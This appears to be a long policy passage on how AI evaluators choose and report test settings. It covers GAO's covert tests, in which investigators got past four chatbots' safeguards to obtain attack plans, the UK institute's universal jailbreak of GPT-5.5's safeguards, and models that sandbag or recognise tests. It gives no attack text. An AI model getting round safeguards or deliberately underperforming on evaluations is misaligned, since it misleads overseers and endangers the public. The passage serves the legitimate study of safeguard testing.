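DeepSeek's new policy uses this moving baseline. A model whose abilities in a given area are below those of the strongest open-weight model falls in the lowest of three tiers and can be released after the applicable safety tests. One that matches the strongest open-weight model needs further analysis, strict safeguards and approval by a committee. One that matches the best closed models also needs a sufficient margin between its remaining risk and DeepSeek's red lines. DeepSeek can therefore scrutinize a model less because a rival has released a more dangerous one. It would be safer to apply the fixed red lines to every tier and use the comparison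 only to decide how much extra work to do.

### Better tools, and weights that stay out

Any reassuring test result goes out of date as tools improve, but with open weights the developer can do much less about it. If someone finds a new way to misuse a closed model, the developer can add a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, but it can't remove the copies other people have made.

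A test before an open release has to account for everyone who will ever use the weights, including people with harnesses built two years later. This is the best reason to assume a stronger attacker than any identified today. The attacker assumed in the gpt-oss study looks exaggerated as a description of a criminal in August 2025, but less so as a guess about what a moderately skilled person could do by 2027.

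Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, made a more general case for this kind of test in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025). He wanted companies to test versions specially trained for the dangerous task, not only the version they planned to sell. One commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't yet exist at release, because outsiders will later retrain it and build better harnesses. Adler mostly agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised versions internally and don't seem to test even those.

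Adler replies that a company can't test the tools of 2028 but can at least test the strongest version it already has. The gpt-oss study suggests that this is worthwhile even when the training adds little, as it did for hacking, because nobody could have been sure of that without trying. The case is strongest for open-weight models. In Lawfare, Adler asked what would happen when a "DeepSeek for bioweapons" became widely available, with dangerous abilities and perhaps no safeguards.

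The objection that such tests assume too strong an attacker applies better to how people use the results than to the tests themselves. The gpt-oss study can roughly support the claim that a well-funded group could raise the model to the level of o3. It does not show that a teenager could make a pathogen with the model, and the laboratory trial is a reason to doubt that for the models of mid-2025. A developer deciding whether to publish weights still needs to know what a well-funded group could do, because it cannot withdraw the weights later.

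Someone should also repeat the gpt-oss test with the harnesses and budgets of 2026. The weights couldn't be recalled after a bad result, but hosting companies could use the result to decide whether to keep offering the model, and the people who defend networks and laboratories would learn what an attacker may already have.

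## Tests with safeguards on, off or hidden

Attackers can avoid a developer's filters by downloading an open-weight model, but those who use a closed model have to get past the filters and the model's trained refusals, and may lose their accounts. Evaluators of a closed model therefore have to decide whether to test it with or without these safeguards.

Evaluators who want to measure what a model can do usually have to turn its safeguards off, because when a filter stops a request, they can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. To measure how well the product resists misuse, they need to leave the safeguards on, in the form that the public gets. Confusing the two measurements can mislead readers. A low hacking score may only show that the filters recognised the evaluator's requests, and a harmful answer from a version without filters doesn't show that any customer could get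 one.

### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get help planning an attack. According to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), each chatbot's safeguards triggered, but the investigators got around them with common techniques and obtained a plan from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

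GAO chose the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to a scenario about a homemade bomb and two to a scenario about the electrical grid. It labelled them A to D and did not disclose which company made each one.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's summary of the full report, gives more details of the design. The investigators used individual accounts under invented identities. They started on free versions and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. Their first prompts came from published sources, including NIST and academic studies, and none worked on any of the four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, adapting their messages to each chatbot's answers. They planned to stop when a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

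If GAO's testers had stopped after the published prompts, GAO would have reported that all four sets of safeguards held. Only the testers' persistence would have changed, not the accounts, models or filters.

GAO checked the plans through research, visits to the suggested locations and interviews with experts. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan got the position of roads wrong and another overlooked high walls that would have hidden the targets. GAO did not verify every step, because of safety concerns and lack of time. Brinsa explains that GAO called a plan viable if a person could likely carry it out, whether or not the attack would succeed.

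### What four successes can show

GAO chose suitable settings for a claim about misuse protection. The investigators used the public products with the released safeguards on, so OpenAI could not repeat its objection to CCDH's use of the API. They also imitated a fairly specific attacker, a patient person with an ordinary account and some common tricks. But they were pretending to know little about AI, and GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. A real beginner might have taken much longer or given up after the first refusals.

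One success is enough to disprove a claim that a chatbot's safeguards always stop such a person. It is weak evidence about how often they fail. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, on every chatbot. The chance of four successes in four attempts is then p⁴, which equals 5% when p is about 0.47:

0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05

Together, the four results are compatible with any success rate from about 50% to 100%. For a single chatbot, with one success in one attempt, the same calculation gives 5% to 100%. Even if the labels leak, nobody can use the results to rank the companies, because the bomb and grid scenarios may have differed in difficulty.

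The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the news coverage, notes that GAO described its sample as not statistically significant. It also quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh, who told reporters that the safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies". Some coverage said instead that the safeguards had worked and that investigators had then circumvented them. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone worried about an attack should care more that investigators circumvented the safeguards than that the safeguards worked at first.

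A larger test would have been feasible. Trying all four chatbots on both scenarios five times each would take 40 runs. At 12 hours a run, that is 480 hours, or 12 working weeks for one investigator, in an audit that lasted from December 2025 to October 2026. Checking 40 plans on the ground would take far longer, but GAO could have checked a small random sample.

GAO's tests also don't show how much the chatbots helped. GAO says the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". All four tests used a chatbot, so GAO had no comparison group. A second team with only a search engine would have shown whether the same work takes weeks without a chatbot. This comparison matters because in the laboratory trial with novices, people with AI did not do significantly better than those with only the internet.

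A third team using chatbots that never refuse would have shown how much the safeguards slowed the investigators. If that team had needed two hours and the investigators ten, the safeguards would have delayed an attacker by about eight hours. Without a third team, the 12-hour figure can't be divided between getting around the safeguards and planning.

### How the companies replied

In its letter to GAO, OpenAI said it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, according to Brinsa. That is a failure rate of 0.9%, which sounds reassuring until one considers how many messages a determined person sends. If each response independently had that chance of crossing the line, the chance that at least one of 325 would do so is:

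1 − (1 − 3/325)^325 ≈ 0.95

This is only an illustration, since the responses in a conversation aren't independent. But it shows why a rate per response is the wrong measure of protection against a patient attacker, who needs a few bad answers and can ignore the refusals.

OpenAI's count may also miss danger that comes from combining answers, because OpenAI judged the answers one at a time, while GAO judged the whole collection. A plan can consist mostly of pieces that are harmless separately, such as the opening hours of a building. If the three bad answers contained everything dangerous, OpenAI needs to block a few specific answers. If the danger came from combining the other 322, a filter that checks single answers won't catch it, and OpenAI would have to monitor whole conversations.

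Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. It told GAO that it took the finding seriously but could not verify it, Mascaro reports. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four companies told GAO they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

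Google's newer models, like OpenAI's update to GPT-5, don't change what GAO found about the product people were using in April. A claimed improvement is also unproven until somebody attacks the new version. GAO could do this with the same investigators and the same stopping rule. If a company's chatbot then held out for 24 working hours, the company would have stronger evidence to show Congress than a letter.

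GAO made such checks harder for everyone else. To prevent misuse, it withheld the details of its results and the model information, although it shared its findings with companies that asked, as ABC News reports. It was right to withhold the techniques and the plans, but it had less reason to hide the model versions. Without them, readers can't tell whether a tested model is still on sale. Because GAO also hid the company names, no company has to answer publicly for a particular failure.

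### The version tested and the version released

GAO tested products that were already on sale, and the companies changed them before it published its results. Other tests take place before release, such as the UK AI Security Institute's test of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If testers find a way past the safeguards, the developer has a strong reason to change them before launch. The test result would then describe safeguards that customers never used.

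A developer can truthfully say that it has responded to a finding if it makes a change that stops the testers' exact messages, but that change may not stop a slightly different version of the same attack. The testers therefore need to try again on the final configuration. An evaluator's statement that it "tested the safeguards" is much more useful if it also gives the version it attacked, what the developer changed afterwards, and whether anyone outside the company attacked the released version.

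Evaluators sometimes have little time for a second round. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026) note that Apollo Research and the UK institute, both outside evaluators, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They recommend keeping a tested model available to evaluators after newer versions replace it, so that others can repeat the work. For safeguards, this would mean keeping the old filters as well as the old model. An evaluator could then run the same attack on the old and new versions to see whether the change made a difference.

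### When a block looks like a failure

Evaluators can see and count refusals, but some safeguards are harder to detect. Brinsa reports that two companies deleted parts of the chat histories the day after GAO finished testing, and that GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. The deletions came too late to affect GAO's results, but a hidden safeguard that acts during a test can change the score without the evaluator knowing.

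In June 2026, Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor objected that undisclosed safeguards in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 left evaluators unable to tell whether a safeguard had blocked the model or the model had failed at the task.

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 30, tries and fails 30, and never gets a proper chance at the other 40 because a safeguard steps in. If the evaluator can see the blocks, the model's ability with that harness and budget lies between two limits:

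30/100 ≤ ability ≤ (30 + 40)/100

The lower limit of 30% assumes that the model would have failed every blocked task, and the upper limit of 70% assumes that it would have solved them all. An evaluator who can't see the blocks will count them as failures and report 30% as the model's ability, with no sign that the true figure could be as high as 70%.

Leaving out the blocked tasks gives a score of 30 out of 60, or 50%, which is right only if the blocked tasks were about as difficult as the rest. They probably weren't, because a filter is most likely to stop the tasks that look most like real attacks.

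A better approach is to run the blocked tasks on a version without safeguards. If time is short, the evaluator could rerun ten of the 40, chosen at random. If the model solved six of them, the best estimate of its overall ability would be 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 54%. With such a small sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 65%, but that is still a narrower range than 30% to 70%. To do this, the evaluator needs to know which 40 tasks were blocked.

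The confusion gets worse if the safeguard passes blocked tasks to a weaker model instead of stopping them. If the weaker model solves ten of the 40 blocked tasks, the evaluator sees 40 successes in total, which is neither model's score. PaperBenchX reports refusals separately, which lets readers allow for their effect on the score, but an evaluator can't do this if the handovers are hidden.

Even when blocks are hidden, the 30 is the right figure for how many of these tasks a customer can get done by asking plainly, because it doesn't matter for that question whether the other 70 were blocks or failures. But a government deciding how worried to be about stolen weights or a new jailbreak needs to know what the model could do without safeguards. Hidden blocks are about the worst kind for that purpose, because they make a capable model look incapable.

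A developer has a reason to hide a block. An attacker who sees one can keep rewording the request until the block message disappears, while an attacker who gets a vague or useless answer may conclude that the model can't help. But hidden blocks also harm honest customers, who may pay for poor answers without learning why, and they harm evaluators.

The developer could fix the evaluators' problem without telling everyone. After the test, it could send approved evaluators a list of the blocked tasks, leaving out which rule blocked each one. Even a count would help, since an evaluator who learned of 40 blocks could report 30–70% instead of 30%.

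### What access each test needs

Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can test only the commercial product can't measure dangerous capabilities reliably. The safeguards may hide what the model can do, and limits on requests may allow too few runs for a meaningful result. They say a developer can instead provide a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests, or access with the classifiers (filters) switched off.

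An evaluator measuring capability usually needs a helpful-only model with the filter turned off. An active filter will still block a helpful-only model's answers, and an ordinary model may still refuse when the filter is off.

Access to the model's written reasoning also helps evaluators distinguish refusal from inability. If the model writes that a task looks like a real attack and then leaves a crucial step out of its answer, it probably held back. If it tries three approaches and runs out of tokens, it probably failed, and a larger token budget might change the result. This helps when a model declines without saying so, although a model that deliberately does badly might not write down its reasons.

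| Claim | Safeguards | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model can or can't do a dangerous task | Off | A version that does not refuse, with filters disabled, plus its reasoning and enough time and tokens |
| The product resists a particular attacker | On, as released | Ordinary accounts on the released version, and as much persistence as that attacker would have |
| The safeguards reduce the attacker's success by a certain amount | On, then off | The same model, harness and budget both times, and a record of every block |

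The helpful-only version, which doesn't refuse requests, should otherwise match the released model. Training that removes refusals could also make a model more or less capable, and the developer might supply a version from an earlier stage of training. An evaluator can check for a difference by giving both versions some harmless programming tasks. If the released model solves 80% of them and the helpful-only version solves 60%, a low score by the helpful-only version on dangerous tasks is weak evidence that the released model can't do them.

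Charnock and colleagues favour giving evaluators access to the model's internal workings and the ability to train it further, so that assessments are as accurate as possible. Wallace and colleagues had this kind of access when they retrained gpt-oss inside OpenAI. Outside evaluators of closed models can't get it unless the developer allows it.

Developers have good reasons to be careful about who gets this kind of access. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a real cyberattack, and one who knows how the filters work could leak ways around them. Charnock and colleagues think measures already used in other industries can manage these risks, such as temporary accounts, records of who did what, and supervised rooms for reading documents. This seems right for a government institute with vetted staff, but it is less convincing for a newspaper or a two-person non-profit,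 which may not be able to protect such a model from a competent thief.

But small organisations can still do useful work. GAO needed only ordinary accounts and persistent investigators to show that the safeguards could fail. A developer has a reasonable security argument for refusing to give an outsider a helpful-only model, but much less excuse for dismissing the outsider's test of the released safeguards because it was done without one.

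### Which part of the system refused

Even when an evaluator can see every refusal, the source of each one matters. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched an index of refusals on December 1, 2026, that separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model. In general, an API refusal happens when a filter on the developer's servers stops a request or withholds the answer, while a model refusal is one the model writes itself.

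Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the Safety Index, which combines four evaluations adapted from public tests with one of the company's own that checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The score is a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, with more weight on the refusals. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score.

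Separating the two kinds of refusal matters because they protect against different people. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, the API's filter refuses 60, the model refuses 30 of the remaining 40, and ten get a harmful answer. The overall refusal rate is 90%. If an attacker finds a way around the filter, the model will presumably still refuse the 30 it refused before, but nobody knows how many of the 60 that the filter stopped it would also refuse. The refusal rate could then be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

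Blocks hid what the model could do in the earlier hacking tasks, and here they hide which requests it would comply with. An evaluator can again narrow the range by sending the 60 blocked requests to the same model with the filter off.

The combined 90% is the relevant figure for use through the developer's API, where both the model and the filter can refuse a request. If the concern is theft of the model's weights, the relevant figure is the model's own refusal rate, since a thief won't run the filter. A developer trying to improve its safeguards needs both numbers to know which part to work on.

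Artificial Analysis says its settings simulate how a motivated actor could use each model. It tests closed models through their developers' APIs and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. CAISI made a similar choice when it compared American and Chinese models. Neither CAISI's comparison nor Artificial Analysis's ranking shows which developer did best at training its model to refuse.

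The choice also makes the index less useful for one of its aims, helping users and decision-makers choose models. A hospital that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter will get more protection than the model's score reflects. It could use that score as a starting point and test the whole system. For a closed model, the hospital would want to know how much of the score came from the API's filter, and whether the filter would still apply to a model bought through a cloud company.

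The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and have no legitimate use. This is sensible for a public ranking because it avoids many arguments about whether a refusal was correct. But it leaves out a problem GAO encountered, where an investigator's questions may look innocent individually and only the whole conversation shows their purpose. Artificial Analysis plans to add more nuanced harms and more sophisticated attacks. Until it does, a model could score very well on the index and still give a plan to an investigator who spends an afternoon asking such questions.

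## What reporting standards, public rules and company policies require

Since mid-2025, several organisations have tried to set out how evaluators should handle settings and what they should disclose. The European Union has a code of practice for developers, the US standards institute NIST has drafted guidance on benchmarks, and groups of researchers and evaluators have written two voluntary standards. OpenAI added its playbook in May 2026. None of these documents binds outsiders such as the ACLU or Proof News, which can test a product on sale with any settings and publish as few details as they like.

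### OpenAI's recommendations

Once the evaluator has stated the claim, OpenAI wants the report to describe the tasks, the tested system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. The tested system includes the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. The budget covers tokens, retries, running time and cost. If the score is still rising at the largest budget the evaluator can manage, the report should call that score a lower bound.

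The validity checks cover problems that make a score misleading even when the settings are right. Besides reward hacking, refusals and sandbagging, OpenAI lists contamination, where the model saw the answers in training or can look them up, and broken problems, such as a task that nobody could complete because a file is missing. These checks could prevent some pointless arguments, such as a developer and an evaluator disputing the temperature when the model failed because of the missing file.

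OpenAI considers it a measurement failure when a capability test is weaker than it needed to be, which it calls "avoidable under-elicitation", but it is vaguer about which user the test should assume. For capability claims, it recommends the tools and budget that "a capable user would reasonably use", and it asks evaluators to specify an adversary only when they test safeguards. A capable user could be a programmer with $50 or a government with $5 million, and the two could get very different scores.

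The playbook also gives little guidance on ordinary use, which isn't one of the three kinds of claim it covers. For example, its recommendations don't settle whether an evaluator should make ChatGPT Health answer with a letter or in prose.

### STREAM's two levels

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and chose 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for meeting all of them. Five of the criteria bear directly on settings.

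| Subject | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The type of person, the kind of misuse and the AI abilities that would help | Also why this test suits that threat |
| Model version | Which version, whether it matches the released one, and whether it had the full safeguards | Also an estimate of the difference in ability, if the evaluator tested only other versions |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether the evaluator tried to get around them | Also how hard the evaluator tried, or why not |
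| Elicitation | The methods, including prompts, tools and harness | Also token or time limits, temperature, and sample prompts where possible |
| Other conditions | Results with major changes, such as different safeguards, or a statement that there were none | Also summary statistics, or the reason for not testing other conditions |

A report can thus meet the standard's minimum without giving its token budget. That seems too lenient for tests of agents, where the budget can decide the result, as it did in AISI's hacking tests. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard mainly for sets of questions, where the budget often matters less, but they say it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. Anyone who extends it should add the token budget to the minimum.

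Their sample text describes the attacker as a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. This description is a good model for other evaluators because it lets readers check whether the settings fit the attacker, which they can't do if a report only mentions "malicious actors".

In another of their samples, an invented model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% when the evaluator also raises the resource limits and takes the best of five answers. Because the last step changed two settings, readers can't tell which one helped. Elsewhere in the sample text, the evaluator picks the highest-scoring of the five answers, which a novice without the answer key couldn't do. The 63.7% is therefore a poor estimate of what the group with $15,000 would get, and readers can work this out only because the report lists its settings.

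Because STREAM grades reports rather than the evaluations they describe, a report on a badly flawed evaluation can earn full marks if it describes the flaws, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. They also let evaluators leave out dangerous details if an independent body, such as a government institute, sees those details and confirms in the report that it has done so.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the Act.

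Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, published in July 2025, signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation techniques that reduce the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by one that deliberately underperforms. The appendix mentions adjusting the computing budget, harness and tools, retraining the model, and improving the prompts. At a minimum, the developer's elicitation must match both what the relevant misusers could do and how people are expected to use the model, including the harness and tools of the products built on it.

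The Code requires developers to test with both a realistic misuser's settings and those of ordinary products. That is a sensible rule for a developer with a large budget. However, it lets the developer decide which misusers are relevant, and a company that considers only amateurs will run easier tests than one that also considers a criminal group with programmers.

Apollo Research (2026) warns that models which can recognise a test and change their behaviour undermine the Code's provisions on robust evaluation. Matching an attacker's harness and budget doesn't solve this problem.

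The Code's rules on elicitation don't bind independent evaluators, but it does help them get access to models. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to let external evaluators test those models for free. An evaluator with free access has less reason to settle for a small budget.

### NIST's draft and the evaluators' standard

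NIST released an initial draft of its voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three groups of practices: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Defining the objective first has much the same purpose as OpenAI's advice to state the claim. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, likewise advises evaluators to explain why they developed a test and which contexts its results apply to.

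The NIST draft covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST acknowledges can't meet every objective. GAO's investigators worked quite differently, changing their messages in response to each chatbot's answers. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, published its own guide for third-party evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*. It leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, and refers readers to the NIST draft for agents. Neither document therefore helps much with safeguard tests, where the choice of attacker matters most.

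The remaining standard, AEF-1, covers the conditions under which evaluators work. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of third-party evaluators that the non-profit Transluce founded and chairs. Transluce lists it on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist dated December 4, 2025. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025), a study of existing evaluation reports, found that most left out conflicts of interest and the type of access the evaluator had.

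### What companies promise in their own policies

Developers have also made promises about their own tests. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may get from the model in practice, because harnesses and techniques keep improving. It also promises to approximate what the relevant adversary could extract, using the best available harnesses and a version of the model that rarely refuses.

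Anthropic made a similar promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It assumed that attackers might find jailbreaks or steal the weights, so it would test models without the safety training that could hide dangerous abilities. It would also consider the harnesses, retraining and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use.

These promises weaken the common objection that external evaluations are fair only if they use the developer's recommended settings. A company that measures danger with an attacker's settings can't reasonably object when an outsider does the same.

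If a test gives only a lower bound, a score just below the danger level shouldn't clear a model. Suppose the danger level is 50 and a model scores 46. If better harnesses add five points every six months, the model will pass 50 within its first year on sale. OpenAI says it accounts for this uncertainty and reassesses its tests as techniques change, but it doesn't commit to a particular margin.

Company promises are often too vague to check. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

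California's SB-53 law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may encourage vague commitments, because a promise to elicit capabilities "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to use at least 50 million tokens per hacking task.

### One invented report

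Suppose an evaluator tests an invented model called Plover and publishes this report:

"We gave Plover 120 questions about laboratory problems, using the company's recommended settings. It answered 41% correctly, compared with 50% for experts. Plover would be of little help to a bioterrorist."

The 41% is accurate, since the evaluator got 49 correct answers out of 120, but it counted 18 questions that a filter blocked as wrong. With the filter off, Plover answers 12 of those 18 correctly, raising its score to 61 out of 120, or 51%. When the evaluator also raises the limit on each answer from 8,000 tokens to 32,000, Plover gets 72 right, or 60%, which is well above the experts' score.

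The table shows which omissions each proposal would catch. The last two columns cover only the Code's appendix on elicitation and AEF-1's clause on conflicts of interest.

| What the evaluator left out | OpenAI | STREAM | EU Code | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plover was a preview version, not the released one | Yes | Yes, at the minimum level | No | No |
| The filter blocked 18 questions | Yes | The filter at the minimum level, the number for full credit | Yes, as a weak test | No |
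| Each answer had a limit of 8,000 tokens | Yes | For full credit only | Yes, as a weak test | No |
| The bioterrorist's skills and money | Only in a test of safeguards | Yes, at the minimum level | Yes, because the test must match the attacker | No |
| The evaluator tried no other configuration | No | Yes, at the minimum level | Probably, since it requires two matches | No |
| The company paid for the test | No | No | No | Yes |

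Under NIST's draft, evaluators would define their objective before choosing a benchmark. This might lead them to notice that answering questions about laboratory problems isn't the same as helping someone make a weapon.

STREAM and the Code address different problems. Under STREAM, the evaluator could get full credit on other configurations by stating that it tested no others because it ran out of money. The test would be just as weak, but readers would know it. Under the Code, a developer that ran this test would have to improve it, but the appendix on elicitation doesn't guarantee that the public would see the settings. A regulator that wanted better tests and better-informed readers would need to combine the two.

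Only the Code is backed by law. The others are voluntary, but an evaluator who wants early access to OpenAI's next model has a reason to follow OpenAI's recommendations. This matters mainly because those recommendations cover the choice of harness as well as disclosure.

STREAM comes closest to calling for results in several configurations. It typically doesn't count a change in how the evaluator samples answers as another test condition, so an evaluator who varied only the number of answers drawn would still need to make a more important change, such as switching off the safeguards. OpenAI allows either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses when an evaluator compares models.

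### Showing the settings to the developer first

The company behind Plover could have quickly spotted the preview version if the evaluator had sent it a list of settings. An evaluator should usually send the developer this list before publishing, but only after finishing the test and saving the results. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a change of settings was made to correct a mistake or to get a more convenient score.

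If the developer points out a factual error, such as the wrong version or answers that the software cut off, the evaluator should correct it and rerun the test. If the two sides disagree about which users matter, the evaluator should test both configurations and publish both scores. The disagreement hardly matters unless the scores are far apart, in which case the difference is a useful finding and the report should explain which users each score applies to.

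The rerun has to be large enough. With 30 of Plover's 120 questions, the margin of error on a score near 50% would be about 18 points either way:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/30) ≈ 0.18

A margin of error of about 18 points is too wide to settle a dispute over a ten-point difference. Using all 120 questions halves the margin to about nine points, and comparing the two configurations question by question would usually narrow it further.

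Tests of safeguards need more caution, because a developer that sees the jailbreak before publication may block only those exact messages. The evaluator should record the date and the version tested before sharing anything, and test new wordings afterwards. The evaluator should still tell the developer early if the flaw is dangerous, because users are better off with a partial fix than none.

A right of reply is most useful when the developer has to be specific. A good reply would name the disputed setting, give the value the developer considers right, and report the score with that value, rather than just say that the study "does not reflect real-world use". STREAM's criteria include describing any notable disagreement over what the results mean and stating how much time people had to interpret them before release. Knowing the time allowed helps readers judge a dispute, since a developer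 that gave the evaluator two days can't fairly complain that it missed something.

The two sides could agree on these steps before the test begins, when neither knows which settings will favour it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators and developers sign an agreement covering access, security, independence and legal protection. That agreement could include a clause on disputed settings, under which, for example, either side may ask for one rerun, the developer pays for the computing, and the evaluator publishes both results.

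### Who has the last word

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They can see far more than GAO could, but usually must accept conditions on what they publish.

METR has worked with Anthropic under at least two arrangements. In one, for a September test of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's report on the model, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR could have withheld its approval, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed.

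METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

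METR thus decided what to conclude, while Anthropic decided which evidence could be published. This is much better than a secret veto, since readers know that something is missing. But it would work badly in a dispute over settings, because if a developer removed the token budget and the harness description, nobody else could repeat the test or judge whether the developer's objection was fair. An agreement should let a developer remove such settings only if an independent body has seen them and says whether they matter, as STREAM allows for dangerous details.

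METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic even though Anthropic had the right to remove information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This one example can't show how often evaluators soften a draft or drop a finding, because those cases stay private.

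AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18 and signed by over 100 researchers and practitioners, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work. It also calls for companies to let evaluators report where they disagree with each other or with company staff. The arrangement for Mythos 5.1 probably does not give evaluators full editorial control, since Anthropic could edit the text. A simpler arrangement would let the company mark errors and confidential facts but let only the evaluator change the wording.

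### Does advice from the developer compromise the evaluator?

OpenAI asks evaluators for the Codex baseline and also gives them specific guidance on how to get the best performance from its models. Evaluators might reasonably worry about this guidance, because a company that chooses the settings can influence the result, and an evaluator who relies on the company's guide may stop looking for anything better.

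One argument for following developers' recommendations is that developers know things about their models that outsiders would take weeks to discover. Z.ai's model did worse in mathematics without the company's prompt. An evaluator who refused such advice on principle would have produced a worse measurement without becoming any more independent. But a developer's tools don't always improve results. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's harness.

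The UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards combined materials from the developer with an attacker's methods. OpenAI supplied a set of malicious hacking requests, and the institute used OpenAI's Codex to build its own attack harness. Its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all of the requests, and the harness reapplied it whenever a safeguard was triggered. Using OpenAI's requests and software didn't prevent the institute from finding a serious flaw, but it may have limited the finding, because OpenAI chose which requests the attack had to work on. The institute could have added some requests of its own.

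An evaluator can also measure what the guide contributes. Suppose the evaluator's own setup completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks and the developer's completes 42, and 22 of the tasks are the same in both. Together they complete:

30 + 42 − 22 = 50

An evaluator who used only the guide would have missed eight tasks that the model can do, and one who ignored it would have missed 20. The best available lower bound on what the model can do at all is 50 tasks, although an attacker would have to pay for both setups to match that.

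The evaluator should run its own setup before using the developer's guide, so that the guide doesn't narrow its ideas, and should publish the guide or at least describe it. Keeping the guide secret is a problem even if its advice is good, because readers can't tell whether the developer recommended the best settings or merely convenient ones. If every evaluator follows the same guide, they will also share its mistakes, and their matching results will look like stronger evidence than they are.

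Advice about settings is a smaller threat to independence than reliance on the developer's own results, because an evaluator can check a recommended harness by trying another one. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on what it knew of earlier models and trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests during ten working days of API access, which was too short a time to check the 212 scores.

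The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says one purpose of outside assessments is to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims. It also mentions adding independent methods, which matters just as much. If an outsider repeats the developer's test with the same settings and gets the same score, this shows that the developer reported the score honestly, but not that the settings were strong enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. To falsify a claim that a model can't do something, an evaluator will often need settings that the developer didn't try.

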